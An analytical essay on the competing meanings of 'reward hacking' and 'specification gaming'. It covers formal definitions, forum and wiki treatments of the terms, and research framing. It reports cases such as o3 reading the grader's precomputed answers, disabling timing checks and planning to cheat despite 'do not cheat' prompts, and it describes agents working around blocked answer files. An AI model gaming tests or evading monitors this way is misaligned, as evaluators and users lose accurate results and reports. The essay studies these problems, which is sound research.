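*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, which might have settled the meaning, but even the paper's title varies. NeurIPS, which published it, lists it as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, though the abstract below that title uses "reward hacking". The conference's poster page has both names among its keywords, and the paper itself calls the subject "specification hacking" at one point.

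The alternative title is unfortunate because "reward gaming" already had a narrower meaning. Skalse and colleagues explain that a 2018 paper by Leike and colleagues used it for getting inappropriately high reward without tampering. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking, and consider the line between the two somewhat imprecise.

Their definition compares two reward functions. The true reward measures what the designer wants, and the proxy is the imperfect substitute that the agent optimizes. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward it can expect, called its return. The two reward functions are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which:

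J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner, but the owner asks only for the attic, so the proxy gives 1 point for the attic and nothing for the other rooms. A policy π that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. A policy π′ that cleans only the attic earns 1 on both. π′ scores higher on the proxy although π is better for the owner, so the proxy and the true reward are a hackable pair.

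An incomplete proxy isn't always hackable. If the owner asks for the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms scores higher on the proxy than another while earning less true reward. But this no longer holds if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen earns 1 on the proxy and 2 in true reward. If the robot instead cleans the attic and the bedroom with a probability of 60 percent, and otherwise does nothing, its expected proxy return rises from 1 to 1.2 while its expected true return falls from 2 to 1.2.

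Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If an agent may use any policy, including randomized ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two reward functions assigns all policies the same value. Almost every practical proxy therefore counts as hackable. This means that some change of policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, though an agent may never make that change. The paper mentions experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimizing deliberately imperfect proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

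Laidlaw and colleagues consider this notion too restrictive to be useful and propose another. They start from a base policy, which represents the ordinary behaviour the designer had in mind. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy. This excludes absurd proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. Reward hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy leads to less true reward than the base policy does.

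Suppose the attic-loving robot replaces a human cleaner who cleaned each room on half of all days, at random. The cleaner earned an average of 1.5 true points a day, and the attic-only proxy correlated with the true reward. The robot cleans only the attic and earns 1 point, less than the cleaner, so it is reward hacking. If the cleaner had cleaned each room only one day in four, the average would have been 0.75, and the same robot would be an improvement. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, the proxy is hackable in both cases.

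Later theorists still define reward hacking in different ways, but they have handled this disagreement well by making clear where the definitions differ. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses Laidlaw and colleagues' definition and notes that it is less strict than the earlier one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) borrows the form of Skalse and colleagues' definition for a different problem, in which an agent exploits errors in a model of how its environment works. It credits them and calls the new problem "model exploitation".

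Neither definition settles what to call it when a model cheats after training, because a model in ordinary use receives no reward. If we substituted a test's scoring rule for the proxy and the tester's wishes for the true reward, the inequalities would still make sense, but they would apply to any system that took the test, however it was trained, and would not show whether training had taught it to cheat. If someone asks a model to fix some code, there may be no scoring rule to substitute.

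### Cheating after training is over

In spring 2025, people were sharing examples of o3 lying and cheating, and many of them called it reward hacking. METR soon published some clear cases. In one, METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. o3's program searched the running test for the correct answer, which the scoring system had already calculated, and returned it. The program also disabled a step the test needed to measure how long it took. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time.

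Byrnes agreed that such behaviour was bad but objected to the name. In his view, behaviour counts as reward hacking only if it gets a high reward in reinforcement learning, and a deployed model gets no such reward. Perhaps o3 had learned to cheat because cheating was rewarded in training. But OpenAI might have trained it in a way that made cheating impossible but left the model ruthless about reaching its goals, and this ruthlessness might have led it to cheat later. Calling the cheating "reward hacking" suggests the first explanation without evidence for it.

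Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic had offered such evidence about Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model sometimes wrote code tailored to particular test cases, and Anthropic attributed this to reward hacking during training. Byrnes became more sympathetic to the claim that reward hacking in training had caused o3's cheating. But he still thought a customer would be wrong to say that o3 had "reward-hacked by editing the unit tests", the small checks that programmers use to catch errors.

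Rauno Arike thought much of the problem came from treating the two names as synonyms, and proposed giving them separate meanings. "Reward hacking" would keep Byrnes's meaning, and "specification gaming" would still mean satisfying only the letter of an objective, whether it came from a reward function or a prompt. Arike credited the idea to a paper in which Palisade Research says it demonstrated only specification gaming.

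Byrnes replied with an example in which a customer, Harry, asks o3 to debug some code and adds, "Don't cheat." If o3 deletes the unit tests, it has violated what Harry wrote, so this isn't specification gaming either. Arike agreed that some behaviour people call reward hacking would fall outside both definitions. In Arike's view, deleting the tests would satisfy the words of a request to rewrite the code and get all the tests to pass, though in an unintended way. If Harry had only asked o3 to debug the code, it would be a failure to follow instructions. Arike considered "don't cheat" a corner case that depends on what the phrase implies.

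Harry's case is a serious problem for the proposal because real models behave this way. METR added "Please do not cheat" to one of its tasks, and o3 still planned to cheat in 80 percent of 20 runs, the same share as with the original prompt.

A commenter called Kei defended the broad use, pointing out that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all used the two names for undesired behaviour that scores well on some evaluation, whether or not it occurs in training. Kei also thought it useful to have a term for this behaviour, and was open to using "specification gaming" or a new term. Kei cited Krakovna's original post and the 2020 article as evidence for the broad use. Byrnes thought the same two sources supported the narrow use, because in their examples some objective does score the result highly. He asked which objective does so when o3 deletes a customer's unit tests.

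METR kept the broad use of "reward hacking" but explained in a footnote that people commonly apply the term to any cheating on tasks, although the model receives no reward for its scores on METR's evaluations. METR takes the cheating as evidence that the model learned to cheat for reward in training and then generalized to similar tests. This explanation is clearer than most uses of the term, but METR treats as established a cause that Byrnes thought uncertain.

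The 2026 LessWrong post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* makes the same complaint about METR's footnote and proposes two new names. "Misspecified-reward exploitation" is when training leads a model to get high reward through a strategy the developers would have preferred not to reward. "Task gaming" is when a model takes shortcuts or cheats on a task given in words. Task gaming covers Harry's case because it doesn't require the model to satisfy the literal request.

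An observer can identify task gaming from what the model does, but to identify misspecified-reward exploitation they must know which reward function was used to train the model. People outside an AI company seldom know this, so Kei was right that they need a name for the behaviour alone.

Task gaming and misspecified-reward exploitation often occur together, as when training rewards a model for rigging its tests. But a model can exploit a misspecified reward without gaming a task, for example when flawed reward teaches it to be sycophantic or to overuse a word such as "genuinely". Task gaming can also occur without misspecified-reward exploitation. The post mentions experiments in which models learned to game tasks despite perfect outcome labels, or from training on documents about reward hacking.

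Some behaviour is hard to classify even under the broad use. In one METR task, models often wrongly assumed that the answers to a programming contest were available and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking because training might have instilled the habit, but said it was unclear whether looking for answers that did not exist was really cheating. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues require that an action score highly, so their definition would exclude these failed attempts. Two evaluators using different definitions could therefore report different numbers for the same run.

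### Why the remedy depends on the cause

Suppose a model writes code that works only for the examples in its tests. If training rewarded it for doing this, developers can improve the tests or the reward. If training graded its work correctly but also taught it never to give up, better grading may change little, and teaching it to admit when it can't solve a task may work better. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* makes this argument and suggests that using one name for both problems biases researchers towards the first explanation.

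Osei gives an example of repairing a reward. An agent moves around a grid of 25 cells, four of which contain dirt, and can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. Its proxy reward counts the cells that a cheap sensor registers as clean. An agent trained on the proxy alone covered two patches of dirt and delivered none to the bin. Osei then trained a second agent after adding penalties to the proxy reward for covering dirt and for ending an episode with dirt picked up but not delivered. This agent covered no patches and delivered two.

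The penalty fits this small world perfectly. Each patch of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view has gone to the bin, under the rug, or into the agent's hands, so for each episode:

proxy gain = true reward + penalized actions

Covering one patch adds 1 to the proxy gain, 0 to the true reward and 1 to the penalized actions. The designer can therefore penalize the exact gap between the proxy and the true reward without measuring the true reward. In real tasks, the gap rarely matches a set of actions so exactly. The penalty also may not explain the whole difference between the two agents, because the second agent also learned from demonstrations of honest cleaning and trained for 800 episodes instead of 500.

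Someone who uses or tests a finished model can't change its past rewards, but can remove opportunities to cheat. Thaman did this by hardening the test environment, which lowered the rate of exploits by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7 percent, with no loss of task success. In the log task, o3 solved the problem honestly once the folder with the grader's answers was gone. But the model itself hadn't changed, so it might cheat again wherever someone leaves a similar file. Rogero describes agents that looked for workarounds when testers blocked their access to leaked answers.

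Instructions are less dependable. METR tried four additions to its prompt, with 20 runs each. o3 planned to cheat in 80 percent of runs with the original prompt, and in 95 percent when asked to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. Asking it not to reward hack lowered the figure to 70 percent, only two runs fewer than with the original prompt. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had more success telling models not to exploit particular features of the environment, or allowing them to give up on a task. Both measures substantially reduced specification gaming but did not eliminate it. The option to give up matters most if the post is right about persistence, and *The Troy Moment* likewise treats persistence after legitimate options run out as a precursor of loophole-seeking.

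METR warns that if training did reward the cheating, penalizing the model whenever a monitor catches it may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor can't see. METR suggests instead using the monitor to find exploits and then fixing them in the scoring code. Another option is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting the reward is acceptable. This is meant to stop a model that learns such exploits from generalizing to worse behaviour, so it helps little if the rewards were already sound.

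The evidence implicates reinforcement learning but doesn't settle which explanation is right. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and found relative increases in specification gaming of 32 to 170 percent. The average increase was 301 percent in coding settings but only 43 percent elsewhere. The models might have gamed similar coding tasks in training, or honest training on such tasks might have generalized badly; the paper leaves both possibilities open. Thaman found exploits in 0.6 percent of runs by DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9 percent by DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share a base model. Their later training could differ in every other respect too, so this comparison can't isolate flawed rewards as the cause either.

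The distinction might also weaken as models change. The post concedes that a model that cared about reward for its own sake would treat training as one more task to game, but its author knew of no such model. Rogero describes research published in July 2026, in which OpenAI and Apollo Research gave o3 conflicting information about what people wanted and what the grader preferred. The model favoured the grader, and did so more as training progressed. This makes the author's assumption less safe, though it doesn't prove that o3 values reward for its own sake.

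### New names for an old pair

The post's terms don't seem to have spread. None of the works in the table appears to use either one. One reader replied that they might adopt the terms, and added that other people say "cheating" instead of "task gaming". *EvalSafetyGap* makes a similar distinction under other labels, separating exploiting learned rewards from exploiting tests and manipulating the environment.

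Other authors have made up their own labels. METR's (2025) dataset of model transcripts includes 103 unprompted examples of "generalized" reward hacking. Thaman's threat model is "evaluation-mechanic exploitation". Byrnes suggested "loophole-finding" and "ruthless consequentialist behavior", among others. These phrases describe overlapping behaviour, so a newcomer now has to learn how they relate to each other, as well as how "specification gaming" relates to "reward hacking".

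"Cheating" may have the best prospects because people already know the word. NIST defines it by the evaluator's intent, so a solution counts as cheating if it defeats the purpose of the test, even if the model broke no explicit rule and had no reason to think it was doing anything wrong. This definition works well for deciding whether a score is valid, but it is less suitable for judging the model because it groups honest misunderstandings with deliberate tricks.

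Usage has matched Arike's division somewhat better. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues nearly follow it, using "specification gaming" for deployment and linking "reward hacking" mainly with training. But five months later Osei used "specification gaming" for an agent exploiting its training reward, which Arike would have called reward hacking. A reader who had learned the terms from Nishimura-Gasparian's paper would misread Osei's.

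Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues guard against this in a footnote, where they explain that "reward hacking" sometimes refers only to exploiting rewards during training, and sometimes to any exploitation of an evaluation function, even after training. Authors who add a note like this can keep the name they prefer, and their readers will know which results they can compare.

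## Forum wikis, glossaries and Wikipedia

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues explain the two senses of "reward hacking" in a footnote, which only helps people who open their paper. A public web page could give the same explanation to anyone who looks up the term, and an editor could correct it when usage changes. Several websites have such pages. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum have a wiki, AISafety.info answers common questions about the dangers of AI, and Wikipedia has an article on reward hacking.

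### How a tag page works

LessWrong's users wanted a reference work long before they had a good one. An index of old LessWrong posts includes a 2009 proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's founder, to use its wiki for concepts, and a 2012 proposal for "a scholarly AI risk wiki". The current system began as a way to label posts. According to LessWrong's *Tagging FAQ*, written when the system was new, the aim was to keep old posts easy to find so that people could build on them.

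Any user can create a tag, and the staff review it afterwards. The creator gives it a name and, ideally, a description, and other users apply it to posts. Applying a tag counts as a vote that it is relevant to the post, and the post keeps the tag as long as the votes total more than zero. Users with more karma, the site's measure of reputation, have stronger votes. If one user applies a tag with a vote worth 2 and another votes against it with a vote worth 3, the total is −1 and the post loses the tag. The tag's page lists the remaining posts, with the most relevant first.

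In *What's a Wikitag?* (February 2025), Ruby described a wikitag as a single page that explains a concept and lists the posts about it. Some pages, which editors mark "wikiOnly", explain a concept but don't list posts, and users can't tag posts with them.

A wiki or glossary page can define a term, direct people who search for a synonym to the same page, and index what others have written. It may do one of these well and another badly.

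Synonyms are the easiest part. The FAQ advises editors to put alternative names in the description so that the site's search finds the page under any of them. Wikipedia goes a little further with redirect pages, which take readers from a variant name straight to the article. Both methods help a reader who knows one name and looks it up, but they wouldn't have helped Byrnes much, because he knew all four of his terms and had no reason to look any of them up.

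Indexing takes more effort, and a forum's index can miss papers published elsewhere. When the FAQ appeared, users could tag posts but not external links, so it suggested listing outside material in the tag's description. A conference paper would appear on a tag page only if someone wrote a post about it or added a link by hand, so the page could index one side of a split literature thoroughly and include nothing from the other.

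The index also depends on everyone using the tag the same way. *Quick Guide to Tagging* asks users to read a tag's description and look at some tagged posts before applying it. But the FAQ warns that many people will skip the description, and that a tag can "drift" from its intended meaning as a result. It recommends self-explanatory names. "Reward hacking" is a poor name by that standard, because people who haven't read the description will apply it both to training failures and to cheating by finished models.

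Editors also have to decide which tags to show most prominently. An editor of LessWrong's main list of concepts once added 26 AI tags, including "Shard Theory" and "Sharp Left Turn", two names that come from forum posts. The editor left out 22 others because they had relatively few posts or low strategic importance. These included "AI Robustness", "Adversarial Training" and "Distributional Shifts", which are ordinary machine learning terms with large literatures of their own. The 22 tags kept their pages, and the editor was open to adding quite a few of them to the list. The editor mentioned only one possible merger, of "ChatGPT" into "GPT". A list that favours topics with many forum posts will tend to hide the names other researchers use in their publications.

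### Synonyms on two sites, a special case on a third

The Alignment Forum's page on reward hacking describes it in one sentence, with "specification gaming" as another name. Reward hacking occurs, it says, when an AI trained with reinforcement learning achieves the literal specification of an objective without the outcome its programmers intended. A link to Goodhart's law follows. The page gives readers a definition and related terms, but the description cites no papers, not even *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* or the 2020 DeepMind article.

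Wikipedia's article, *Reward hacking*, opens in almost the same words. The match is too close to be a coincidence, so the two pages aren't independent evidence that the terms are synonyms. Wikipedia's opening used to put "specification gaming" first, but by March 2026 "reward hacking" came first. The editors may have been following recent researchers' preference for "reward hacking", or just matching the article's title. The change makes little practical difference, because readers still see both terms in the first sentence.

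A more important flaw in the shared definition is that it covers only AI trained with reinforcement learning, whereas Krakovna and colleagues' definition covers any objective. Wikipedia's own examples don't fit the narrower definition. Evolutionary methods produced both the GenProg program that deleted its answer file and Karl Sims's 1994 creatures, which were supposed to walk or crawl to a target but grew tall and fell on it.

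Wikipedia's references connect the literatures much more than its definition does. They include the 1998 paper on the circling bicycle, the digital-evolution anecdotes, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2020 DeepMind article and METR's report on cheating by recent models. A reader who knows any one of these can find the rest on the page.

As of October 2024, AISafety.info's answer to *What is reward hacking?* instead made reward hacking a special case of specification gaming, which it defined as any attempt by an AI system to achieve its objectives in unintended ways. Specification gaming counted as reward hacking when the system was a reinforcement learning agent and its objective was a reward function. The examples included the boat and an imagined cleaning robot that earns reward for reducing mess, so it makes messes to clean up.

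On this account, the boat is an example of both, but the creatures that Sims evolved are only specification gaming, because he didn't use reinforcement learning. Thaman also treats specification gaming as the broader term. Under the Alignment Forum's definition, the creatures are neither.

The reference site Longterm Wiki links to all three pages together. A reader who follows the links will read twice that the terms are synonyms and once that they aren't, but no page explains that authors disagree. A sentence about the disagreement would help more than another definition. It could also mention the distinction that *Confusion around the term reward hacking* draws between exploiting a flawed reward in training and cheating on a task, which a list of synonyms can't express.

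### What came over from Arbital

In February 2025, LessWrong gained a large body of older writing about alignment from Arbital, a website that its creators had hoped would succeed Wikipedia. The project ended in 2017, and by 2025 the site loaded slowly or not at all, and nobody could log in. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* explains that the LessWrong team worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to move Arbital's public pages. Yudkowsky had written about a quarter of a million words of them, mostly on subjects related to alignment.

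LessWrong also copied some of Arbital's features. A "lens" is an alternative page on a concept, which readers open from a tab. Editors can write several summaries of a page, which appear when a reader hovers over a link to it. A red link marks an idea that still needs a page to explain it. Readers can "like" pages and lenses, and the main list of concepts puts the pages with the best-liked lenses first.

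Lenses are meant to solve a common problem with wikis. If an expert rewrites a page, the previous author may want the old version back. One commenter under the announcement explained that with lenses, the expert can leave the old page alone and write a competing one, which may replace it if readers like it better. Another commenter described lenses for different audiences, such as machine learning programmers and decision theorists. That would suit a split literature, since each group could read about the concept in its own vocabulary on one page. The commenters disagreed about what to call the feature, suggesting "version", "variant", "alternative" and "perspective". One thought "lens" sounded like a mechanically generated view of the same text.

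Red links may be less helpful. A red link shows that no page exists under that name, but not whether the same idea has a page under another name, so an editor who sees one may write a duplicate.

Most of the imported pages made more sense as wiki pages than as tags, so LessWrong began letting users create wiki pages without tags too. These pages can define a concept, but they have no list of posts, so editors have to add links to recent work on the same problem by hand.

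### Old terms beside new ones

*Unforeseen maximum* is an imported page that needs such links. Yudkowsky, in *Unforeseen maximum*, describes a programmer who gives an AI a goal because the best way to achieve it seems to be something good. The AI then finds another way, which the programmer hadn't thought of. If U is the goal, V is what the programmer really values, x is the option the programmer expected and x′ is the one the AI found, the trouble is that:

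U(x′) > U(x) and V(x′) < V(x)

Yudkowsky's example comes from a 2009 talk by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed that an AI should maximize its gains in compressing what it senses. Schmidhuber expected this to lead to science and art, because understanding something lets you describe it more briefly. Yudkowsky replied that the AI could make larger gains by building a device that encrypts long, regular streams of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. The streams would look random until the AI received the key, and then it could compress them almost completely.

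Apart from notation, these are the two inequalities that Skalse and colleagues used years later to define a hackable pair of reward functions, with U as the proxy and V as the true reward. Yudkowsky also requires that the programmer failed to think of x′. A reward can therefore be hackable without having an unforeseen maximum, for example when the programmer knows that a robot could hide dirt under the rug. But every unforeseen maximum of this form involves a hackable pair.

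The page relates the concept to seven others from Arbital, including "nearest unblocked strategy" and "missing the weird alternative", but does not mention reward hacking or specification gaming.

"Edge instantiation" has the same problem. Yudkowsky's Arbital page *Edge instantiation*, which he last edited in March 2016, argues that the highest-scoring solution to a problem tends to be an extreme one. If you ask for as many smiling faces as possible, the best solution makes each face as small as possible, because you did not constrain its size. In the next example, an agent told to fill a cauldron floods the workshop because more water scores higher. If the designer forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms, it builds other agents to carry the water. If the designer gives full marks for four buckets and nothing extra for more, the agent may still build helpers to raise its chance of success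 from 99.9 to 99.99 percent.

This argument about why patches fail would interest people who study reward hacking, but they are unlikely to find it by searching for that term. Osei's penalty for covering dirt and the fixes METR suggests for exploits in the scoring code both close loopholes that someone has already found. Yudkowsky expects a very capable system to find another. The argument may not apply to current models, and Yudkowsky thought the problem much less severe for less advanced agents.

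The Alignment Forum's *Edge instantiation* page makes one connection to outside work, classing edge instantiation as a kind of "perverse instantiation", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term. The earlier edits preserved on LessWrong mostly reword sentences and repair links, such as changing "UnforeseenOptimum" to "UnforeseenMaximum". In August 2026, the page still listed no current names for the idea. Adding "also known as reward hacking" would be wrong, because edge instantiation includes a claim about extremes that reward hacking does not. An accurate explanation of how the idea relates to current terms would take two or three sentences.

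In the announcement's list of recommended reading, LessWrong's staff did translate another term, noting beside "context disaster" that it would now be called "misgeneralization". The note is helpful, but the two terms don't match exactly. In a context disaster, a system behaves well during development and badly once it has more options. Yudkowsky applies the term both to goals that a system learns in training and to goals that a programmer writes. Suppose a programmer tells an AI to maximize smiles. While the AI is weak, it can only do this by making people happy, but once it is powerful it makes tiny smiling faces. This is a context disaster, but Shah and colleagues would not call it goal misgeneralization, because the goal was wrong from the start. Someone who goes straight to a page that mentions "context disaster" also won't see the note, because it is in the announcement.

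### Who does the upkeep

Someone would have to add a few sentences to a few dozen pages, which is not much work. LessWrong welcomes edits to unfinished pages, but the announcement sets a substantially higher bar for changes to the best imported ones, especially those written in a single author's voice. This protects good writing, but it may also deter someone who only wants to add a current name. Adding a lens or a new summary instead would avoid this problem.

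The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki also combines articles with tags. In a forum thread about its upkeep, a staff member named Aaron guessed that volunteers could keep the wiki going with 15 to 20 hours a month. For it to flourish, Aaron estimated three hours a year for each of 500 articles, or 125 hours a month. A commenter thought 15 to 20 hours was far too low, since several earlier wikis of this kind had failed and information goes out of date surprisingly fast. Aaron replied that outdated information is a bigger problem for a company's internal wiki, where passwords and menus change, than for pages about concepts.

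Aaron has a point, because very little in *Edge instantiation* has become false since 2016. But the people who might need it now use different terms. This problem is easy to miss because the page still reads well to anyone who knows the old ones.

Users can also keep tagging posts while a page's text goes mostly unedited. The history of the Alignment Forum's *Wiki/Tagging* page shows that users added 15 posts to its index but edited its text only twice, in November 2020 and February 2025. This one page may not be typical, but the difference is understandable, because tagging a post takes a few seconds, while revising a definition requires knowing how several groups use the word.

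Writers could put their effort into Wikipedia instead, as some people in the EA Forum thread suggested. Pablo, the forum wiki's main author and a Wikipedia editor for 17 years, had tried that for a few months and found the results disappointing. Wikipedia requires a subject to be notable, and Pablo thought concepts such as "patient philanthropy" would not qualify. "Edge instantiation" might well fail the same test. Reward hacking has passed it, so an editor could mention the older terms in its article if a reliable source connected them.

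### An experiment with chemistry articles

Wikipedia's reach would make the effort worthwhile if researchers use what they read there. Citation counts can't settle whether they do. Only about 0.01 percent of scientific articles cite Wikipedia directly, but universities discourage citing it, and authors may feel no need to cite a fact that is already in an encyclopedia. Thompson and Hanley (2017) tested the question with a randomized experiment in *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*.

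Thompson and Hanley looked for graduate-level chemistry topics that Wikipedia didn't cover, and paid doctoral students $100 an article to write about them. The students wrote 43 articles. In January 2015, the researchers uploaded a randomly chosen half and held back the rest as a control group. They then compared all 43 with papers published in 50 leading chemistry journals during the six months before the upload and from three to nine months after it.

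They measured how similar an article was to a paper by treating each as a list of word counts, v₁ and v₂, and calculating:

similarity = (v₁ · v₂) / (‖v₁‖ ‖v₂‖)

The similarity score is 1 if two texts use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 if they share no words. For example, the texts "agent reward" and "agent proxy" would have a similarity of 0.5. Thompson and Hanley also gave rare words more weight, since sharing a technical term is more informative than sharing a common word such as "also".

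The average similarity between an article and a paper was about 1.48 percent before the upload. It then fell by 0.026 percentage points for the control articles, because chemists were gradually moving on to other topics, and rose slightly for the uploaded articles. The difference between the two changes, 0.033 percentage points or about 2 percent of the starting level, was statistically significant.

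This small effect is an average over many papers, most of which had little to do with the topic. Thompson and Hanley found the change concentrated among the most similar papers, and estimated that each Wikipedia article influenced roughly 250 of them to some extent. The effect was strongest in introductions and only weakly significant in methods sections. Authors describe earlier work and choose their terms in the introduction, so a crosswalk would be most likely to have an effect there.

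Thompson and Hanley's experiment also tested the effect on citations. Each article cited two or three academic papers on average, so randomizing the articles also randomized these references. In one statistical model, papers cited in the uploaded articles received 91 percent more citations than papers cited in the control articles, but in a simpler model the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. Because there were only 107 cited papers, the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Some authors may also have copied a reference from Wikipedia without reading the paper.

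In 2017, Thompson and Hanley reported that people without access to journals benefited disproportionately, but the later version of their paper found the largest effect among authors in the richest countries and no significant effect in the poorest. One possible reason is that people need access to the papers an article cites to benefit fully from it.

The results are encouraging for alignment, because if chemists pick up wording and references from Wikipedia, AI researchers probably do too. A flawed definition could spread in the same way, which is a good reason to correct the one that leaves out evolutionary methods. But Thompson and Hanley did not study literatures that use different names for the same problem. A page that cites two groups might bring both more citations without leading either to cite the other.

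A forum wiki also has far fewer readers than Wikipedia. The uploaded chemistry articles, or the longer pages that Wikipedia's editors merged them into, averaged more than 4,400 views a month each. The EA Forum's tag pages had just over 2,000 views a month in total when Aaron gave the figures, before most of the wiki's content was online. When Thompson and Hanley repeated the experiment with 45 articles on econometrics, the statistical side of economics, those pages had less than a thirtieth as many views as the chemistry articles, too few to detect an effect of the expected size.

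Forum readers might make up for some of this, because a large share of them write about alignment. LessWrong could test this by adding current names and a few outside papers to a random half of the Arbital pages, then checking whether later posts use those names and cite those papers. Posts appear faster than journal articles, so the results wouldn't take long. But with so few views per page, the experiment could easily end like the one in econometrics. The missing names would be worth adding whatever the result.

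## Overviews that restate alignment as machine learning problems

Problem overviews are for people who begin with machine learning, whereas current names on old wiki pages would help those who begin with the forums. An overview takes a concern that others have raised in philosophical or forum language, restates it in terms of objectives, agents and data, names it and proposes experiments. A researcher can then work on the problem without having read the forums, which is convenient but also makes it easy to leave the earlier work uncited.

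The best-known overview of this kind is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). Much of the public discussion at the time was about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *Concrete Problems* says that such scenarios are unnecessary and could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. It focuses instead on accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design. Near the end, it briefly credits the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute with earlier work on safety, but notes that this work was more philosophical and had not focused much on modern machine learning.

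### Where the five problems came from

The overview illustrates all five problems with a robot that cleans an office. The problem of negative side effects arises because a reward function usually covers one task and ignores everything else. A robot that earns reward only for moving a box will probably knock over a vase in its path. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but an office contains too many breakable things to list. Stuart Armstrong had discussed a version of this problem informally as "low impact agents", and Amodei and colleagues cite Armstrong's 2012 appeal for help with the mathematics. They looked for a general penalty on changing the environment, which in its simplest form would be:

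reward = task reward − λ · d(s, s₀)

Here s₀ is the starting state, s is the present state, d measures the distance between them, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The formula is flawed because if a colleague moves a chair, the robot can raise its reward by putting it back. A better penalty would compare the present state with the state that would have resulted if the robot had done nothing. But "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is already holding a heavy box, since letting go is dangerous. They suggested a first experiment in which an agent pushes a block past a different arrangement of vases each time, without being told that vases matter.

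Amodei and colleagues started their discussion of reward hacking from Goodhart's law and wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal. They called reward hacking a generalization of wireheading and described six ways it can arise. Their examples, drawn from several fields, included an advertising system that displays popular ads in larger type, which makes them more popular still. They also included an evolved circuit that was supposed to keep time but turned into a radio and picked up the regular signals of a nearby computer. Two years later, Krakovna's list also combined evolutionary examples with reinforcement learning ones.

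They also answered the objection, still raised today, that a bad objective just reflects an incompetent designer. They argued that if unrelated systems fail for the same few reasons, researchers can study those reasons. The overview helps readers connect it to some older work because it includes the terms "wireheading" and "Goodhart's law", but it doesn't mention "edge instantiation" or "unforeseen maximum", the terms used on Yudkowsky's Arbital pages.

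Scalable oversight is the problem of training a system when good feedback takes too much time or effort to give often. The best measure of the robot's work might be how happy a user would be after inspecting the office for several hours, but nobody can do that for every training example. The overview restates this as "semi-supervised reinforcement learning", in which the agent sees its reward only some of the time. The simplest proposed experiment shows the agent its reward in a random 10 percent of episodes to test whether it can learn nearly as quickly as an agent that always sees it. This discussion draws heavily on an informal essay by Paul Christiano, one of the six authors.

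The other two problems needed much less restating because machine learning researchers already studied them. Safe exploration concerns agents that learn by trying things, such as a robot that experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Amodei and colleagues considered it arguably the most studied of the five and referred readers to existing reviews.

Distributional shift occurs when a system meets situations unlike its training data. For this problem they drew on statistics and econometrics as well as machine learning. One of the methods they describe gives each training example x a weight:

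w(x) = p\*(x) / p₀(x)

Here p₀(x) is how common such examples are in training, and p\*(x) is how common they are in use. Suppose 90 percent of a speech system's training recordings are quiet and 10 percent are noisy, but half of its users are in noisy places. Quiet recordings get a weight of 0.5 / 0.9, about 0.56, and noisy ones get 0.5 / 0.1, or 5. If the system makes errors on 2 percent of quiet recordings and 20 percent of noisy ones, its unweighted error rate is 3.8 percent, but the weighted rate, which predicts its error rate in use, is 11 percent. The method assumes that the relation between a recording and its correct transcript stays the same. Amodei and colleagues warn that this assumption is untestable, so a system that relies on it could fail without anyone noticing.

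The list therefore put concerns from the forums beside problems that machine learning researchers already took seriously. This probably made the unfamiliar concerns easier to accept, and it connected all five problems to a large technical literature.

Later readers have not always kept the connections the overview made. Roytburg and Miller write that it operationalized the concerns of Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They relate side effects to Bostrom's paperclip problem, in which an AI pursues a trivial goal at everyone's expense, and reward hacking to Yudkowsky's scenarios of deceptive goal-seeking. Both comparisons are reasonable, but the second is loose because the circling boat involved no deception. A reader who relied on it would miss that Amodei and colleagues built on wireheading and Goodhart's law.

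### A new division every few years

Amodei and colleagues grouped the problems by where the design goes wrong. Side effects and reward hacking arise when the designer has written the wrong objective. Scalable oversight is a problem when the designer can judge the results but doing so often is impractical. Safe exploration and distributional shift are problems when the objective is right but the system has too little data, poor data or an inadequate model.

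DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) instead classifies safety problems by comparing two functions in small test environments. The agent sees a reward function, while a hidden performance function measures what the designers want. If the two match and the agent still behaves unsafely, it has a robustness problem. If they differ, it has a specification problem. Side effects, safe exploration and distributional shift kept their names among the suite's eight problems, but reward hacking became "reward gaming".

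In September 2018, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini added a third category, assurance, which covers monitoring and controlling a system in operation. Krakovna's announcement, *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (2018), quotes their hope that the three areas would be "a useful categorisation for ongoing and future research". That November, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) adopted the term "specification problems" and cited both sources.

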